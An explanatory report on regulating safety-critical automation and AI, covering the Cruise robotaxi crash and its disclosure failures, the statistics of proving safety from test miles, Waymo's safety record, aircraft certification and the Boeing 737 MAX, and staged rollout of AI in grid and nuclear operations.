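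Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. CalMatters (2023) reported that the CPUC limited Cruise's public service to nights until August 2023, when it let the company carry passengers around the clock.

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian near Fifth and Market Streets and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before stopping. The car then began pulling over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

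Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to a classification error. The car had tracked the pedestrian correctly before the collision, but its software classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to move to the edge of the road after a side collision, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the car did not recognize that it was already in the outermost lane.

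Cruise met with the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, asked for the full video and received it on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's deployment permit because, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It suspended the driverless testing permit the same day, and the CPUC stopped Cruise's driverless passenger service.

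Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's findings in January 2024. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The staff did not tell them what was missing. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

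Cruise faced more serious consequences in later cases. It had also left the dragging out of a written crash report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency. Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million federal penalty in September 2024, and in November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December.

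Cruise recorded the crash, chose which video to show the DMV and knew what the recording showed. The DMV found out because it happened to talk to another agency, which Fortune identifies as NHTSA. The suspension came three weeks after the crash, and for the first part of that time the DMV did not know it had a reason to act.

The 2026 rules would help with some of this. The DMV can now formally request information about an incident and suspend a company that misses the deadline or gives misleading data. The rules also require a data recorder, but it only has to keep the 30 seconds before a collision, so it might not have captured the Cruise car dragging the woman afterwards.

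### Britain and the US federal government

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify safety information about a self-driving vehicle. The penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result, and individuals can be prosecuted as well as the company.

Under the Act, a government authority must decide that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before anyone may use it as a self-driving vehicle. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, then takes responsibility for how it drives. If the vehicle travels without a person on board who could take charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government must set safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than the average for all drivers, which includes crashes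 by people who were drunk, tired or speeding.

The Act also has inspectors investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame, much as air accident investigators do. They can enter premises and take evidence, so they don't have to rely on what a company presents to them. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which is roughly what San Diego wanted.

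Britain has little experience of how its system will work in practice. In June 2025 the government brought forward permits for pilot passenger services to spring 2026, but scheduled the full system for the second half of 2027. California has used its rules for years, and they have failed publicly at least twice.

The US federal government has no equivalent of either system. NHTSA sets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. They need a federal exemption only if a vehicle departs from a standard, for instance because it has no steering wheel. No federal standard covers how well software drives. NHTSA has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021, and it can order a recall. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

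The states therefore decide who may operate automated vehicles, and a company can choose among the states. Driverless trucking developed in Texas while California barred it (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). California now counts up to 400,000 miles driven elsewhere towards each 500,000-mile requirement for trucks, if the company supplies the same reports as for miles driven in California.

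### How little a safe test proves

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, and that each crash is independent of the others. The chance of no fatal crash in *n* miles is then e^(−rn). If a company drives *n* miles without one, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give such a clean record only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

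Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this formula in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that its cars were no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The required mileage has changed little since. NHTSA put the US rate at 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, and at that rate the requirement would be 238 million miles. Its early estimate for the first half of 2025 was 1.06, which would raise the requirement to 283 million. Showing that a car is better than a human driver takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the car's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a company would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have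 a good chance of showing it.

The table applies the formula to California's requirements, with a human rate of 1.1.

| Miles with no fatal crash | Where the figure comes from | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Both test phases for a car | 3,000 | about 2,700 times |
| 1 million | Both test phases for a heavy truck | 300 | about 270 times |
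| 9 million | All companies' California test miles in a year | 33 | about 30 times |
| 275 million | Kalra and Paddock's target | 1.1 | equal |

A car 100 times as deadly as the average human driver would have about a 90% chance of finishing both test phases without killing anyone. The required test miles can show that a system copes with ordinary traffic and can reveal frequent faults, but the DMV can learn almost nothing from them about deaths. The annual total in the table, taken from the California State Assembly paper, covers the year to November 2025 and combines different companies' systems, so it doesn't support a claim about any one of them.

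Companies try to get around the problem with simulation, staged encounters on test tracks and data on minor crashes. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can estimate their rate after a few million miles. A simulation can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times, but it can only include situations that someone has thought of or the cars have recorded. Few engineers would have thought to test what a car does when a pedestrian is already underneath it.

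### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for their injury rates to be compared with those of human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared crashes during Waymo's driverless miles up to January 2025 with police-reported crashes by human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. They adjusted for minor crashes that people never report. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but Waymo employees wrote it.

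Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on police reports. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), by a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covers 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance. Its property damage claims were 88% lower. The advantage was almost as large against recent cars with modern safety features, so it was not mainly due to older cars in the human-driven group.

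Waymo later extended the comparison on its own safety website to 127 million miles, up to September 2025. It reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80% fewer with any injury.

Waymo took part in all three analyses and chose their methods. Outsiders can check part of the work because NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but the mileage figures come from Waymo. Errors in the crash reports or the mileage seem unlikely to explain gaps this large. On the surface streets where it has driven most, Waymo probably injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

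The evidence on deaths is still weak. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both, another vehicle hit the Waymo car. With two events instead of none, the 95% upper limit on the rate rises from 3/*n* to about 6.3/*n*, or 5 per 100 million miles over Waymo's 127 million, which is more than four times the US death rate. The comparison is rough because the US rate counts deaths rather than crashes per vehicle and includes rural highways, but a better-matched comparison would still rest on only two events. A large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it doesn't measure them.

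### Does gradual expansion solve the problem?

Gradually expanding passenger service can supply the miles that test fleets can't accumulate in a reasonable time. Waymo now provides more than half a million trips a week. If the average trip were five miles, its cars would carry passengers 275 million miles in a little over two years. All of California's test fleets together would need about 30 years to drive that far at their recent pace.

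Expanding in steps also limits the harm while the company gathers evidence. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would kill about 0.1 people on average in its first million miles, and 27 million miles without a death would be enough to rule out a rate that high. If the company went straight to 275 million miles, the car would kill about 30 people on average. Small early steps can therefore catch a very dangerous system before it kills many people. They are much less useful for telling a car slightly worse than a human from one slightly better, and by the time there was enough data to do so, the public would already have taken the risk.

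The formula also assumes that *r* stays the same. Waymo updates its software, adds vehicle models and moves into new places, so its early miles may be weak evidence about its current cars. For example, nearly all the miles in the safety studies came from surface streets, and Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles only in November 2025.

On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company halted freeway rides in four metropolitan areas, updated its software and resumed them in late July. Three of its cars later entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Nobody was hurt. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways because it considered the service "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California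 Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

The DMV was able to handle this case better than Cruise's. It acted before anyone was injured, and it stopped rides on one type of road while letting them continue on surface streets. Someone had to notice the cars among the construction crews, because the injury statistics would not have prompted the DMV to act when an excellent average can hide a repeated failure in one uncommon situation.

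The May repair evidently did not work well enough, even though Waymo had judged it good enough to resume service. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo will again supply the evidence, and the DMV will decide whether it is sufficient.

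## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers, like robotaxi companies, can't run enough tests to show that fatal failures are as rare as they need to be, and the failures in aircraft must be even rarer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU, must certify the design of a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The maker must show that any one failure likely to destroy the aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule used for driverless cars, showing this through test flights alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that long.

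Regulators look mainly at how the maker designed and checked each system, and require more work where a failure would do more harm.

### Hazard classes and software levels

The manufacturer's engineers assess what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped working or acted when it shouldn't. They put each failure in one of five classes. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly the manufacturer must develop any software that could cause it.

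| Hazard class | Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to cope reliably | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
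| Minor | Slightly more work or a slightly smaller safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E | 0 |

The billion comes from a rough calculation in the regulators' guidance. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. Each one's share is then:

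(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Engineers can often meet such a target for hardware by adding a backup. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A backup doesn't protect against a programming error, because two computers running the same program will fail in the same way at the same moment.

DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for airborne software, sets objectives for planning, writing, reviewing and testing the program, but it does not set a failure probability. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and people who did not do the work must check much of it.

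### Why a neural network does not fit

DO-178C relies on tracing between requirements, code and tests. Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when it has less than 30 minutes of fuel left. An engineer turns this into a detailed requirement to compare the fuel in the tanks with the rate of use, and a programmer writes the code to do so. A reviewer can follow the requirement to those lines of code and to the test that checks them. The reviewer can also trace any line back to its requirement, which exposes code that no requirement calls for.

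Now suppose that a neural network must find a runway in a camera image. The method breaks down in stages:

1. The engineer can still write the overall requirement, such as finding the runway from three miles away in daylight.
2. The engineer cannot divide it into detailed requirements. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, explains that the trained network itself takes their place. It may consist of thousands of numbers, and none of them means anything like "look for two parallel lines".
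3. The reviewer cannot work backwards either, because no single number serves an identifiable requirement. An unwanted behaviour could be anywhere in the network.
4. Counting how much of the program the tests have run reveals almost nothing. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.
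5. The engineer may be unable to list the ways in which the network could fail, so the usual analysis of what each failure would do to the aircraft is incomplete.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) adds that some AI systems give different outputs for the same input, which makes tests hard to repeat. This affects language models that choose their words partly at random. It matters less for the networks that aircraft makers now propose, which stop learning before installation and respond consistently to similar inputs.

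Mathematical proof can replace some of the lost tracing. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that a neural-network version of a collision-avoidance system met exact safety properties. But *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit of such proofs at a few thousand neurons, because larger networks require too much computation. The collision-avoidance network also had the unusual advantage of imitating a table of correct answers that engineers already had, and no such table exists for every possible picture of a runway.

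EASA wants makers to show that their tests cover all the conditions the system will meet. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing those conditions into boxes and checking the data in each. If each condition is split into ten bands, the maker has 1,000 boxes to fill for three conditions, such as distance, height and brightness, and 10 billion for ten conditions.

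### What regulators plan for AI

EASA is writing general rules first. EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by the role left to people. Level 0 systems collect and analyse information without a link to a decision. Level 1 systems help a person decide. Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, and level 3 systems may leave people no chance to intervene in time. These levels are separate from the software levels A to E. A tool that only advises a pilot is level 1, but bad advice could still be dangerous.

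In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. They cover levels 1 and 2 and set general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics, partly to apply the EU AI Act to aviation. The group that helped draft them included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA's guidance on level 3 is at an earlier stage. The agency published a draft in June and took comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026).

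The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. It agrees with each applicant on what evidence to provide, records this in an "issue paper", and plans to turn the results into general guidance later. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network. The pilot can ignore the network's suggestion, so the function needed only level D. Collins and the FAA agreed on a way to show that the network complied with the rules.

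The FAA wants to move from such cases to more dangerous functions as it gains experience. In 2024 it thought methods for the most critical functions might be possible in three to five years. It gives low priority to AI that keeps learning in flight. A manufacturer can retrain a network on the ground, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The roadmap has no equivalent of the change plans that the FDA approves in advance for medical devices. The FAA also planned to release papers in early 2026 on particular uses of AI, but it set no date for formal advisory circulars. On September 28, 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts.

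Both regulators are helping with a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It adds data management and model training steps to the normal development process. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first edition to networks that learn from labelled examples before installation, and to software level C or below. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The bodies had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of December 31.

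EASA will also refuse AI in level A and B components at first, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. This is sensible because mistakes at level C or D should do limited harm, but it works only if the function is assigned to the right level.

### How the 737 MAX passed review

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. The software that failed, which contained no AI, had been assigned the wrong hazard class.

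The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

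On both flights the sensor wrongly reported a dangerously high angle. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it with switches on their control columns, and MCAS pushed it down again about five seconds after they stopped. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The code did what Boeing had specified, so checking it against the specification would not have revealed the danger.

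Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. That classification allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. If Boeing had classified the failure as "catastrophic", it would have had to ensure that no single fault could cause it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the several cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. A House of Representatives committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA.

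Boeing employees made many certification judgements on the FAA's behalf. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a unit inside the company determine whether parts of a design meet the rules. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff. The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the safety assessment that covered MCAS, but later delegated the review to Boeing.

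The original MCAS worked only at high speed, activated only when the angle of attack and acceleration forces were both high, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. Boeing also removed the acceleration requirement at low speed. It decided that the hazard class was unchanged and did not update the assessment it had given the FAA.

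The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that some FAA test pilots knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. A panel of US and foreign regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so few people could see the system's full effect. Keeping the review inside the FAA might not have helped much, because its engineers would have been reading about a weaker system than the one on the aircraft.

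Deception was also part of the failure. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that sets training requirements. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

### When delegation works

The FAA relied on manufacturers' staff for certification work long before the MAX. A manufacturer's engineers know their own aircraft best, and the agency would struggle to hire enough people to replace them. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The safety record also supports delegation. From February 2009 until January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person.

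The argument for relying on developers' expertise is stronger for AI. The FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that it "cannot rely on its conventional aviation experience" to oversee AI, and it has hired only a few specialists. But an agency that needs a developer's expertise may also be unable to tell when the developer is wrong.

Delegation is safest where a question has a clear answer, such as whether a seat survived the required load. Letting a company decide how bad a failure would be, or how quickly a surprised crew will react, is much riskier because the company can save a lot of money by giving a reassuring answer. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The regulator should make those judgements itself, learn promptly of any change that affects them, and have enough experts to challenge the company.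 The company's delegates also need protection from their managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the delegates who responded reported undue pressure.

Congress wrote several of these conditions into the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must approve the individuals in a company's certification unit, and the company can face penalties for interfering with their work. Before the FAA delegates findings about a critical feature of an airliner, it must review the maker's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Makers must also disclose safety-critical information and report design changes that would materially alter it. The FAA's *N 8110.120* explains how they should mark this information so that reviewers notice it.

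The disclosure rule fits the MCAS case closely, but it relies on the maker to recognise that a change is material, and Boeing had decided that the 2016 change was not. A safer rule would require makers to report any increase in what an automatic system can do, whatever they think of the risk.

Congress has since come under pressure to speed up certification. The Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, a bipartisan bill, is mainly meant to help makers of electric air taxis (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*). It would require the FAA to set criteria for when a problem deserves an issue paper. This could spare applicants some needless delay, but issue papers are also the FAA's main way of examining AI, so the criteria should still allow them for AI systems. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has also called for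 faster approvals, citing foreign competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*).

### Grounding and compulsory repair

Regulators keep their power over an aircraft after they certify it. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to affect other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, and nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft without following it. The FAA usually asks for comments first, as it did in October 2026 when it proposed inspections of 980 Airbus helicopters over a flaw that could disconnect a main rotor control (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Proposes Torque Inspection AD For 980 Airbus Helicopters*). In an emergency, a directive can take effect immediately.

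The FAA made too little use of this power after the Lion Air crash. Its November 2018 directive changed the instructions for pilots but left MCAS as it was. The next month, the FAA estimated internally that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the Ethiopian crash, China and the EU grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13, 2019.

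The US grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA ended it in November 2020 with a directive that required new software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a trial flight for each aircraft. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event, and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA also approved new pilot training, including simulator sessions.

A repair can go much faster when a safe version of the software already exists. In late 2025, after a JetBlue aircraft suddenly lost height and passengers were hurt, Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer on its A320 family. On November 28, EASA ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft before their next normal flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and most needed only an earlier version of the software. By December 1, Airbus counted fewer than 100 still to be fixed.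 Regulators and makers know who operates every airliner and can keep an unrepaired one on the ground, whereas a water utility may not know that it has a vulnerable controller.

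## Power grids and nuclear plants

No US agency certifies the software in a grid control room the way the FAA certifies an airliner. Grid operators choose their own tools but must keep the grid within safe limits whatever tools they use. Nuclear regulation is closer to aviation's, because a regulator licenses each plant and reviews changes that could make it less safe. Both industries use AI mostly to make forecasts, search documents and advise staff, and give it little direct control of equipment.

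### What AI does in the power sector

Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, so operators have to predict how much power people will use and how much the wind and sun will provide. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes how machine learning improves these forecasts. A bad forecast can leave the operator short of generation, but the operator soon learns how wrong each forecast was, so it can easily tell whether the model is getting worse.

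Language models are more often used for document work. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that it would install an AI search tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, where staff spend a lot of time searching technical records.

California's main grid operator, CAISO, reviews requests to take power plants and transmission lines out of service for maintenance, and must check whether two lines that back each other up would be out on the same day. As reliability coordinator for much of the western US, it receives more than 500 new requests for power plants and 200 for transmission every day, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time.

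CAISO now uses Genie, a set of AI agents from the supplier OATI, to help with this. Each night Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flags anything unusual. It also answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* gives the example of an operator who has 200 outages to evaluate and uses Genie to find the three most relevant documents among hundreds. In 2025, when the project was still a pilot, CAISO officials Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan promised in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the tool's suggestions would remain advisory. Staff still make the decisions now that Genie is in daily use.

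Khuhro, an OATI executive, reports figures on speed but not on how many faulty requests Genie misses, which matters more for reliability. When utilities asked about missed events at an industry panel in 2026, the speakers recommended comparing the AI with older methods and keeping a person involved as a second check. Human review helps less than it seems to, because a reviewer who starts with a list of flagged requests may look less carefully at the others.

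Genie both handles documents and makes recommendations, and the recommendations are riskier. ERCOT also describes machine learning that gives operators real-time recommendations, which they may have only minutes to check.

AI with direct control is rarer, though not new. Neural networks have adjusted the air and fuel settings of some coal-fired boilers since the 1990s, within limits that the ordinary control system enforces. Most grid automation follows fixed rules. For example, a relay disconnects a line when the current gets too high. Such a rule is much easier to check in advance than a learned model.

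An operator may also get AI without setting out to buy it, because suppliers are adding it to the main types of grid software, from real-time control to outage management. *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, by the CSDET group at Idaho National Laboratory, analyses how these features vary between products.

### Who has authority over the US grid

On August 14, 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. For more than an hour, its staff did not realise that their lines were failing. The regional coordinator might have warned them, but its monitoring program was not working for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst forgot to turn its automatic updates back on after fixing it. About 50 million people in the US and Canada lost power. Reliability standards were voluntary at the time, and Congress made them enforceable in 2005.

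| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Approve reliability standards, send them back, or order NERC to write one | Write a standard itself |
| North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Draft standards, put them to an industry vote, audit companies and fine them | Put a US standard into force without FERC |
| State utility commissions | Oversee local distribution, and decide what many utilities may charge customers for | Relax the federal standards |
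| Grid operators and utilities | Choose and test their software, and run the grid | Blame the software for a violation |

In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing sites (Patel (2026), in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). By mid-October a draft had passed its final industry ballot. The draft covers sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

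These standards treat data centres as customers that could disrupt the grid. They do not cover AI in the control room, and FERC does not appear to have ordered similar standards for it. NERC has been fairly positive about AI as a tool. When the Department of Energy asked for views after the October 2023 executive order on AI, NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* focused on the potential benefits for reliability.

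### Standards that already apply to AI

NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the main grid within 15 minutes. They do not single out AI, but they apply to AI in such a system as they would to any other software. Four of them matter most:

- **CIP-002** requires the company to identify these systems and rank them by their possible impact.
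- **CIP-004** covers staff training and who may have access.
- **CIP-007** requires the company to check for security patches at least every 35 days. It must then install them or plan a compensating measure.
- **CIP-010** requires a record of each system's approved configuration, called a baseline, and controls on changes to it. The most important control centres must test changes before making them.

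Other NERC standards require transmission operators to assess the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes and have a process for dealing with poor data or analysis. Control room staff who make real-time decisions need NERC certification. If an AI tool gives them bad advice and they overload a line, their employer is still responsible.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The CIP standards mainly cover security, not how an operator should decide whether a model is good enough to use. Voluntary guidance on operational technology from CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and their partners does cover that decision, with four principles: understanding AI, considering whether it suits the plant, setting up governance and testing, and building in oversight and failsafes.

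In their second principle, CISA and its partners tell operators to check whether an established tool would do the job before they try AI. This is good advice for a control room, where every new component adds ways to fail. An operator that still wants AI should protect the data it shares. Network diagrams and safety documents stay useful to an attacker for years. Voltage or pressure readings normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them for much longer.

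Governance starts with dividing responsibility among the operator, the AI developer, the equipment supplier and any contractor. The agencies also want the operator to keep an inventory of its AI components and everything that relies on them. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.

Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

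Suppliers should list a product's software components, and contracts should specify whether the supplier may train models on the operator's data and where it will store that data. A large utility can probably get such terms, but a small water company may have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

The agencies acknowledge that most technical standards for AI were written for office systems, and that it is unclear whether current methods of explaining a model's decisions are adequate for industrial plants. BP and several companies that sell security products contributed to the guidance.

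### From replay to bounded control

Under the guidance, operators first test AI away from the live plant, but they decide how much testing is enough. Suppose a grid operator wants a model that recommends how to relieve an overloaded transmission line, usually by raising the output of some power plants and lowering that of others. It could introduce the model in five steps, with a reason to stop at each one.

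| Step | What the model does | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Works through recorded days, using only the data available at the time | It does worse than the existing method, or its advice would have overloaded another line |
| Simulator | Handles invented emergencies | It gives unsafe advice, especially when sensors fail or data arrives late |
| Shadow mode | Receives live data, but nobody acts on its output | It does clearly worse than in replay, or answers too slowly |
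| Advice | Makes recommendations to staff, who decide | Staff accept deliberate errors in drills, or ignore most of the advice |
| Bounded control | Acts by itself within fixed limits | It loses its data or tries to exceed a limit, or the fallback fails a drill |

A computer can replay years of records quickly, but the records only show what happened after the staff's own decisions. If the model recommends something else, the operator needs a physics-based program to calculate how the power would have flowed. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has described a design in which AI agents call such programs, according to Khuhro. An agent would also rerun the standard check of whether the grid could survive the loss of a line or power plant once its recommendation was followed. The laboratory considers these steps necessary because language models sometimes invent types of grid data that do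 not exist.

Grid operators already train their staff on simulators, which they can also use to test how an AI model handles rare emergencies. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, shows a training simulator working with a digital twin, which is a detailed computer model of the real grid. If the AI model gets through 300 varied emergencies without giving dangerous advice, its highest plausible failure rate is about 1% by the 3/*n* rule. That estimate applies only to emergencies like those simulated.

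Shadow mode tests the model with live data, which may arrive late or contain errors. It is a poor test of how the model handles emergencies because they are rare. If serious overloads happen four times a year on average, and independently of each other, the chance of seeing none in a three-month trial is e^(−1), or about 37%. The operator should therefore keep the model in shadow mode until it has been tested on a minimum number of overloads, even if that takes more than a year.

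When the model starts giving advice, the operator also has to test its staff. Trainers can put wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and count how many the staff accept. If staff accept nearly all of them, human approval adds little safety and the operator should not rely on it. The tool is not worth its risks if staff ignore nearly all its advice, including the good advice.

In the last step, the model might control a battery within 10 megawatts of its normal schedule. A simple conventional controller would enforce the limit and return the battery to its schedule if the model stopped responding. Besides limiting each move, the controller should limit the total change and how often the model can act, because repeated small moves can add up, as they did with MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX.

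Automatic control is most tempting when events move too fast for people, but staff then have little chance to correct a mistake. So a model's good results as an adviser do not justify letting it act without human approval, since its advice may have looked good only because staff rejected the worst of it. Before giving the model control, the operator should recalculate its results as if staff had accepted all of its advice.

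### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have thought harder than grid regulators about what to do when testing cannot prove that AI is safe. In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) jointly published a set of principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sorts AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. A tool that helps engineers design a safety system could do serious harm, but the engineers have time to check its output. An algorithm that controls or protects a reactor could do as much harm and leave no time for a check, so it would have to work properly or something more robust would have to catch its failures.

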